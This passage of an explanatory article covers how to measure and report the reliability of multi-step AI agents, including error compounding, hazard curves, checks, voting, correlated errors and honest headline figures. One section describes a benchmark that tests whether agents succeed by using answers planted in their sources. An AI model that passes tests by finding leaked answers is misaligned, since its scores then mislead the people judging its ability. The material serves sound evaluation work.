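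Noorain and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much a mistake harms later calls. The estimates were 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another, but the true value under this scoring rule was exactly 1 for both. The model showed none of the usual signs of a bad fit.

They also rescored the saved runs, counting a call as right if it was right for the number the agent actually held. By this measure, llama-3.1-8b was 15% less likely to make a right call after a mistake than before one (89% interval 2% to 27%). For allam-2-7b, the other small model, the figure was 32% (7% to 50%). Mistakes still made later calls worse, but by much less than scoring against the fixed path implied. The allam-2-7b result is weak evidence about recovery, because the model tended to go against the odd-even rule when choosing a tool.

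With this method, a high score no longer means that the agent completes the task. An agent that makes a mistake on the first of six calls and then follows the rule perfectly gets five of the six calls right but ends with the wrong number. Testers also can no longer use a single answer key, so scoring takes more work and results from different systems are harder to compare.

The invoice agent's final result should be scored against a fixed answer, because a tax figure computed perfectly from the wrong classification is still wrong. Fixed answers are a poor way to score the steps of a task that an agent can complete in several ways, such as fixing a bug. Real agents can also often look up a value again and correct an earlier mistake, which Noorain and colleagues' hidden formulas ruled out. They haven't tested how well their result applies to such tasks.

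### A half-life for agents

The formula pⁿ has a counterpart for tasks measured in time. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, among runs that haven't yet failed, the *hazard*. If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon T₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

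P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

Ord thought the reasonably good fit suggested that long tasks are sequences of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on very long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

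In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a more flexible curve, which can be written as

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two versions give:

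| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

The choice of curve therefore matters most when estimating very reliable performance, where there is the least evidence. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one Ord now prefers, and it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

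### A falling failure rate from a mixture of tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling hazard can arise even when the hazard within every task is constant, provided that some tasks are harder than others. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A falling hazard therefore does not necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work.

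Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 90% chance:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still successful after 10 steps | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| Still successful after 20 steps | 82% | 12% | 47% |
| Failure rate per step, steps 1 to 10 | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Failure rate per step, steps 11 to 20 | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |

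The failure rate across all tasks falls from 4.6% to 2.8% per step, even though no task becomes easier. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so their share of the runs still successful drops from half at the start to 28% after ten steps and 13% after twenty. The same kind of selection raised conditional accuracy in the invoice example.

As in that example, simple multiplication underestimates the success rate. The average step accuracy at the start is 94.5%, and 0.945²⁰ is 32%, but the true rate is 47%.

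Zhao shows that a curve with a falling hazard is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. Running each task more than once helps to distinguish these possibilities. In the example, an agent that attempts every 20-step task twice succeeds both times on 34% of them. If all the tasks were equally hard, the figure would be 0.47² = 22%. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Some tasks are evidently much harder for agents than others.

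Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs, and none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on. For some of the strongest models, it seemed to rise. But this reading assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments give a reason to doubt that.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, a starting number and a list of multiplications and additions to carry out in order. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were identical. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs on the short version (697 of 800), but in 72% of runs on the long one (573 of 800).

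Multiplying the short result by itself gives an estimated 76% chance (0.87 × 0.87) of completing 48 steps. In the long version, fewer than 76% of runs got even the first half right, and Zhao's other results imply that at most 22% got all 48 steps right.

In a follow-up experiment, most of the decline came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. Asking for more steps while keeping the list the same length made little difference. Zhao also compared 48-step and 96-step versions with a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The success rate on the first 48 steps, which both versions share, was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step version, and about half of that drop came from the longer list.

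When Qwen3-8B received the correct value after step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to roughly what it had been on short tasks. In practice, someone would have to check that value before restarting.

These were arithmetic problems given to two fairly small models without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. Still, a step's accuracy can depend on the length of the whole task, even when the step and everything before it are the same. A developer who wants to multiply step rates should measure them in chains as long as those the agent will face.

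### Recovery, checking and retries

Multiplying step rates can also underestimate an agent's success rate, because it treats every mistake as final. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps. The tasks differed, so these figures aren't a clean comparison between models.

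Recovery makes a large difference in a long chain. With 95% accuracy per step and no recovery, an agent completes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it fully recovers from 18.7% of its errors, it completes 44%, and if it recovers from 54.8%, it completes 63%. (This assumes that errors are independent and that a corrected error does no lasting damage.)

Many agents check their work deliberately. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step's accuracy after an imperfect check:

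p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

The check catches a share c of errors, and the agent repairs a share r of the caught errors. The check also wrongly flags a share f of correct steps, and the agent ruins a share b of those by trying to correct them. Checking helps only if (1 − p) × c × r is greater than p × f × b.

Suppose p is 95%, the check catches 60% of errors, the agent repairs half of those, and the check wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. If the agent ruins 10% of the wrongly flagged steps, checking raises the success rate on ten-step tasks from 60% to 63%. If it ruins 20% of them, checking lowers the success rate to 57%.

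The break-even point in this example is 16%. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step it is only 3%, because the check has fewer errors to fix and more correct steps to spoil. A check that helps a less accurate agent can therefore harm a more accurate one.

Repairing half of the detected errors is realistic. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents almost always checked their finished work, and when a check correctly found an error, they repaired it 49.4% of the time on average. Individual agents ranged from 24% to 76%.

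When an agent redoes a step until an automatic check accepts the result, each retry gives the check another chance to accept a bad one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that if every attempt is bad and the check wrongly accepts a bad result with probability α, the chance that one gets through within m attempts is 1 − (1 − α)^m. If the check misses 5% of bad results, the chance is 23% over five bad attempts. A developer who measured the check's error rate on only one attempt per task would greatly underestimate this risk.

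Redundant steps can also raise success above the product of the step rates. An agent might be able to find a customer's order by either its number or the customer's email address. If each search works 90% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one works 99% of the time. The second search adds nothing if both fail only when the order is missing from the database.

### Voting and shared mistakes

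Voting applies the same idea to a single step. Several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question, and the system uses the most common answer. Patel and colleagues calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, assuming the errors are independent. In a chain of 100 steps, this would raise the success rate from 0.6% to 89%.

Now suppose that on 1% of steps all five voters make the same mistake, and that on the other steps they make enough independent errors to bring each voter's overall error rate to 5%. Each voter is as accurate as before, but the success rate over 100 steps falls from 89% to 34%.

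Voting has worked extremely well in at least one long chain. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, called the small model GPT-4.1 mini separately for each vote on a move and accepted an answer once it led every other by three votes.

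If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99.9%, an agent that used a single answer for each move would have essentially no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

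Even here, the votes weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When MAKER's developers kept every answer, this happened considerably more often. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

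The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, because the prompt supplied a correct strategy and each call needed only the current position and the previous move. For voting to work, the right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer will be the first to lead by three votes 77% of the time.

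Upstream judgments can easily fail this last condition. In four of five runs on one brain tumour hypothesis, the VERITAS agents made the same misguided adjustment for tumour grade, so a majority vote across the five runs would have kept the mistake.

Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

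*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten.

The average correlation between pairs of models can underestimate how often every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on 2.3%. No vote among these models could score above 94.8%, because a vote can't select an answer that none of them gave. With only 17 such problems, the exact ceiling is uncertain.

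### Finding the step that fails

The best use of conditional figures is diagnosis. End-to-end success shows how often an agent fails, but a developer also needs to know where.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, gave agents tasks in which they had to find a value, carry out some other actions, and then reuse the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. It found the value in only six runs and completed five of those. Nine of its ten failures were therefore runs in which it never found the value, so its low completion rate mostly reflects trouble finding the value rather than remembering or reusing it.

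Shao and colleagues first tried giving the value back to the model later in the task. They learned almost nothing from this test, because both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of five matched pairs. They then tried a hint that helped the model look for the value without revealing it. In a larger study, they compared runs that received this hint with matched runs that received an equally long message with no useful content. They later repeated the study unchanged on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

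| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, neutral message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Found the value, hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Completed the task, hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task once the value was found | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

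The last row also includes runs that received no message.

The hint helped the older model find the value but made the newer one less likely to find it. The newer model also completed fewer tasks with the hint, though that difference could be due to chance.

The two models need different improvements. With the neutral message, 30 of the older model's 31 failures happened before it found the value, so better reuse of the value could have saved at most one run. For the newer model, 50 of 51 failures happened after it found the value. A developer who relied on the older model's results to improve the newer one would work on a step that the newer model almost always gets right, and might make it worse.

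Task difficulty explains little of the difference in success after finding the value, even if the newer model finds it on harder tasks. With the hint, the older model found the value in 88 of 92 runs on the same set of tasks and completed 86 of them.

Shao and colleagues don't know why the newer model fails after finding the value. Nearly every run of the newer model finds the value, so they could now repeat their first test, in which they gave the value back later in the task.

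## How to report the reliability of a multi-step agent

Conditional figures help a developer find the step that fails, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how often it completes the whole task correctly. So a report should open with the end-to-end success rate over every case the agent was given.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading a different headline figure could be. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, includes 131 tasks in which an agent must look up certain facts and then take exactly one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. GLM-5.2, running in the agent software ZCode, succeeded in 97.7% of the runs in which it finished looking things up before it acted, but in only 32.1% of all runs, mostly because it acted too early. In nine of the ten set-ups tested, the first rate was between 93% and 100%, while the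 second was between 31% and 61%.

Most parts of the report described below are existing practice. Several benchmarks already report end-to-end success first, publish intervals that account for related cases, or run each task several times. Combining these in one table, with separate rows for abstentions and crashes, and the rules for counting human help are proposals.

### The flow table

Reports of randomised trials usually include a diagram showing how many people enrolled, received each treatment, dropped out and entered the analysis. A table can give similar counts for an agent, as this one does for the 1,000 invoices from the first section.

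| | Classification | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that reached the step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent abstained | 0 | 0 |
| Run crashed | 0 | 0 |
| Reached the step with everything right so far | 1,000 | 860 |
| Right at this step and every earlier one | 860 | 792 |
| First error at this step | 140 | 68 |
| Accuracy among cases right so far | 86.0% (860 of 1,000) | 92.1% (792 of 860) |
| Share of all cases still right | 86.0% | **79.2%** (792 of 1,000) |
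| Accuracy when testers supply the classification | | 90.0% (900 of 1,000) |

The table has two rows for cases that reached a step because this agent carries on after a mistake. The last row comes from a separate test and doesn't belong in the multiplication.

Shu and colleagues wrote the accounting rules for their robot missions. Under these rules, testers should print the counts beside each conditional rate. For example, the full version of the robot succeeded at the object search in 21.2% of the missions that got that far (the 7 of 33 from the first section), and a simpler version succeeded in 20.0%, which works out at only 2 of 10. The 95% interval for 2 of 10 runs from about 6% to 51%, so the simpler version's rate is very imprecise. Shu and colleagues' own results table gives only the percentages, so readers have to work out the counts.

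By the chain rule, the conditional rates for successive steps multiply to the total (0.860 × 0.921 = 0.792), whether or not the errors are independent. If no case reaches a step with everything right so far, the conditional rate for that step is undefined, and reporting it as 0% would wrongly attribute failures to an untested step.

Steps that the agent never attempted don't count as new failures. The full robot failed 167 of its 174 missions. The first failure came at leaving the building in 95 missions, outdoors in 16, at entering the second building in 30 and at finding the object in 26. A tester who also counted unattempted stages as failures would record 167 failures for the object search, although the robot attempted it only 33 times. Shu and colleagues also ask testers to say whether such shares refer to all cases or only to failed ones. Failures at leaving the building make up 55%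 of all missions and 57% of failed missions.

To count as right, a step has to produce a correct output, not just any output. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn a request into a structural model of a building and then analyse it. With only general engineering guidance, the agents produced a model in 87.0% of 1,350 runs, but the model matched the reference in only 25.0%, and the whole task succeeded in 22.0%. All three percentages are of the full 1,350 runs, with missing results counted as failures. A flow table that recorded only whether a model existed would make modelling look like the agents' strength, even though most runs went wrong at that step.

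### Fixing the list of cases

Testers should settle the list of cases before the first run. Otherwise they can always find a reason to drop some of the cases that went badly, such as a blurry scan or an unclear customer request. Each exclusion may be defensible, but testers don't look as hard for reasons to drop successes.

Shu and colleagues saved their list in advance and used it for every method. They aimed for 200 full missions but got 174 because some small scenes didn't have enough valid routes. The shortfall doesn't bias the comparison, since it didn't depend on how the robots performed.

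Thinkingbox is a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) removed tasks with broken tools or ambiguous goals, but also tasks in which conversations with language models repeatedly failed to end. They state that a model's failure was not in itself evidence of a broken task, but some of the removed tasks may simply have been hard, which would make the published success rates somewhat too high.

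A report also needs a rule for counting crashes, since benchmarks treat them differently. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. Shu and colleagues exclude runs in which the outside model service failed and report their number separately. If an agent crashes on 30 of the 1,000 invoices and gets 792 right, its success rate is 79.2% under the first rule and 81.6% under the second. The headline figure should use the first rule, because a customer whose invoice crashed has no tax figure, whoever was at fault. The second figure can follow it, since it is fairer for comparing models when the network went down during one model's test.

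Testers can also rerun cases that an outage interrupted, provided they set the rule for reruns before testing. If they rerun cases because the result was wrong, they give the agent a second chance that it won't have in use.

Abstentions should have their own row because a wrong answer usually does more damage than no answer. If the agent passes 60 of the 140 invoices it would have misclassified to a person, its end-to-end success rate stays at 79.2%, but the number of wrong results falls from 208 to 148. Severity weights could reflect this improvement in a single score, but separate counts of wrong results and abstentions are easier to check. Dividing the 792 correct results by the 940 invoices the agent finished gives 84.3%, but this is another chained metric, and an agent could raise it by abstaining on everything difficult.

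### An interval that allows for related cases

With 1,000 unrelated invoices, the 95% interval for the success rate is

0.792 ± 1.96 × √(0.792 × 0.208 / 1,000) = 0.792 ± 0.025

or about 76.7% to 81.7%.

Results on real invoices are rarely independent. If 100 suppliers sent ten invoices each, an agent that misreads one supplier's layout may get all ten wrong. The formula treats these as ten independent errors, which makes the interval too narrow. If results for invoices from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be about 1.9 times as wide (√(1 + 9 × 0.3)), or about 74.4% to 84.0%.

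Testers can calculate the interval without knowing the correlation by using a *cluster bootstrap*. They draw 100 suppliers at random from the list, allowing repeats, include all ten invoices each time they draw a supplier, and recalculate the success rate. They repeat this several thousand times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The method works poorly with only a handful of suppliers.

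Repeated runs of one task are correlated in the same way. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every Thinkingbox task, for a total of 10,140 trials per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its trials. Treating those trials as independent would give a confidence interval of 65.6% to 67.4%. They instead resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 trials together, and got an interval of 62.8% to 70.2%, which is about four times as wide.

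Even a correct interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were selected for the test. It doesn't account for differences between the test set and the real work. Li and colleagues say that their tasks are not a representative sample of what businesses do.

### Repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. Three measures describe this:

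- the chance that one attempt succeeds
- the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, often written pass@k
- the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, often written pass^k

If an agent succeeded in *s* of *n* trials of a task, the last two can be estimated by asking what would happen if someone picked *k* of those trials at random:

at least one of k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

all k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

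Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 15 successes in 20 trials and three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.1%, and the chance of three successes is 39.9%. Testers then average these chances over tasks.

The table shows results for four of the models on Thinkingbox. The last column is the share of the 507 tasks that each model completed in all 20 trials.

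| | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but they fail in very different ways. GPT-6 Astra always completed 231 tasks and never completed 147. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt at only 31 tasks, but it was inconsistent on 408. A company could find out which kinds of task GPT-6 Astra can't do and send them elsewhere. Kimi-K3's past failures are much less informative, because nearly any task might fail next time. However, retries would help Kimi-K3 more if the company can reliably recognise a correct result.

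Qin and colleagues ran each task three times. They chose not to report the chance of at least one success, because that would reward retrying and their benchmark is about single attempts. Instead, they report the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three trials, in some, or in none. On tasks that start from an image or drawing, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher single-attempt success rate than a combination of GLM-5.2 and GLM-4.6V (68.7% against 64.0%), but completed a smaller share of tasks in all three trials (40% against 46%).

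Testers should also state how they calculated the all-*k* figure. Li and colleagues publish a higher figure for most models, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 then adds 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 of a task to the total. They chose this method because the formula above gives zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart, but their method overestimates consistency on average. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the plain share of tasks solved every time (241 of 507), so they seem to have calculated that one differently. Reporting the counts of tasks avoids the problem.

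### Counting help from people

If a person corrects the agent's work between steps, the final result reflects the work of both. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 classifications and corrects 80 of the 140 wrong ones, 20 on easy invoices and 60 on hard ones. At the success rates from the first section, the tax step then gets 853 invoices right. The report should give both results, 79.2% for the agent alone and 85.3% with review. It should also say how much work the reviewer did, which here was reading 1,000 classifications and changing 80 to get 61 more correct results.

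The conditional rate falls although the total improves, as in the HIV testing campaign. The tax step's accuracy among correctly classified invoices drops from 92.1% to 90.7% because the reviewer's corrections added mostly hard invoices to that group.

To measure the agent alone, testers can save each answer before the reviewer sees it and let the agent finish a copy of the case without help. If doing this for every case is impractical, a random sample will do. Cases that the agent hands over entirely to a person stay in the denominator. If the person finishes one correctly, it counts as a success for the combined system but not for the agent.

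In many benchmarks, a language model plays the user. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer, under instructions to cooperate, keep to one goal and state only facts from its brief. These instructions come close to giving the agent correct input. Real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds, which Li and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the simulated customer's 19,390 replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

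### Rewriting a misleading claim

Suppose the 1,000 cases were insurance claims instead of invoices, with the same results, and the company advertised its agent as "92% accurate at resolving claims". An honest version would be:

> Of 1,000 claims received, the agent resolved 792 correctly without human help (79.2%, 95% interval 76.7% to 81.7%). It misjudged the type of 140 claims. Of the 860 whose type it got right, it resolved 92.1% correctly (792 of 860).

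If the company has room for only one number, it should report 79%. It should also define "correctly" somewhere, for example as paying the same amount an experienced claims handler would have paid.

### When labels for every step cost too much

The headline figure requires only the correct final result for each case. Labels for the intermediate steps are expensive, and people agree on them less. When two annotators assessed a sample of SafeActBench cases, they agreed 95.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported the agent's action, but only 86.7% of the time on whether the agent had established each individual fact.

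A team can avoid most of this work by labelling the steps only in a random sample. With a sample of 200 of the 1,000 invoices, the 86.0% estimate for classification would have a margin of error of about five points either way. That is enough to see that classification causes more errors than the tax step. If the team checks failed cases more often than successful ones, it has to weight the results to avoid verification bias.

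Automatic checks are another option, as long as people audit them. Lin and colleagues had reviewers examine 300 of their program's verdicts on whether an agent had enough evidence to act. The reviewers overturned 3 of the 150 positive verdicts and 2 of the 150 negative ones.

Reference-input accuracy usually takes the most work to measure, because it requires a correct upstream result for every test case and a second set of runs. A team can leave this figure out unless it wants to diagnose a particular step.

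### When several paths are right

One fixed path is a poor standard for a job that an agent can do in several ways. Thinkingbox instead compares the database at the end of a run with the correct final state, so any path passes if it makes every required change and no others. Lin and colleagues check the path but accept any order that respects the dependencies between actions and any source that establishes the necessary fact. Such a checker is hard to program correctly. In an early audit, a date-handling error caused theirs to reject four valid runs that had found the evidence in another way. They fixed the error before the main tests.

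Checking the final state doesn't help when several outcomes are acceptable. Li and colleagues left such tasks out, so each Thinkingbox task has one correct final state. For jobs like writing a report, testers have to describe what any acceptable result must contain. They can count an upstream judgment as right if it still allows an acceptable result. That standard is looser than matching a reference, and two testers may apply it differently, so they should label some cases independently and report how often they agree.

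### Right answers for the wrong reason

An agent can also reach the right result by an unreliable process. Suppose it checks the details of one charge and then refunds a different charge for the same amount. If the second charge was also a duplicate, the final state is correct. Lin and colleagues count this run as a failure because the agent never checked the charge it refunded. A company that requires such a check should include it in its definition of success.

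The agent may also have found the test's answer during the test, for example on a web page that discusses the benchmark. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) presents a benchmark, AcquaBench, for testing whether an agent's success depends on finding the answer this way. It runs each question in three versions: with only the intended information, with an added source that states the correct answer, and with the same source stating a wrong answer. The agents reached their sources through four interfaces, so the 135 questions gave 540 runs per version.

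| | No planted answer | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the extra source gave the correct answer than when it gave a wrong one, so their success depended on the planted answer, not merely on being prompted to search more carefully. This gap includes both the help from correct answers and the harm from wrong ones, since every model did worse with a wrong answer than with none.

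Planted answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one without them but 0.6 points lower when the correct answer was available, though the reversal could be due to chance.

Searching the logs for a page that contains the answer isn't enough to rule this out. In a 36-question version, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, neither sufficient alone. The planted answer still changed the success rate by 11.8 points for one model and 14.6 for another, but their detector, which looked for a single source that matched both the question and the agent's answer, no longer worked.

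These results come from small, older models and one set of trivia-style questions, so the size of the effect may be very different for current agents. The test also measures only whether an agent would use a leaked answer, not how often it found one in the original runs. A developer whose agent browses the web could run the three versions on a sample of cases and report all three rates, but should also say which sites the agent could reach. The comparison matters when the test is supposed to show that the agent can work something out, though in many real jobs the agent should find the answer in a document.

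### The least a small team should report

A team with a few dozen test cases and no statistician can still publish an honest result. It needs five things:

1. how many cases entered, where they came from, and confirmation that the team fixed the list beforehand
2. how many came out right, what "right" means, and a 95% interval
3. how many the agent abstained on and how many crashed
4. how many involved human help
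5. both counts behind any accuracy figure for a single step

With 40 successes in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 67% to 89%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative to a buyer than "80% accurate".

If the team can do more runs, adding new cases usually improves the precision of the headline figure more than repeating existing ones. With one trial for each of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 5 would have been about 4.1 points either way, and using all 20 trials per task narrowed it only to 3.7. The interval for Kimi-K3, whose results varied more between attempts, narrowed more, from 4.3 to 3.1. A sensible plan is to run every case once, then repeat a random subset three times to see how consistent the agent is.

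Some teams can't observe the final result, perhaps because a tax office takes a year to respond. They should say so beside the headline number and name the outcome their measure stands in for, as CONSORT-Surrogate recommends for medical trials.
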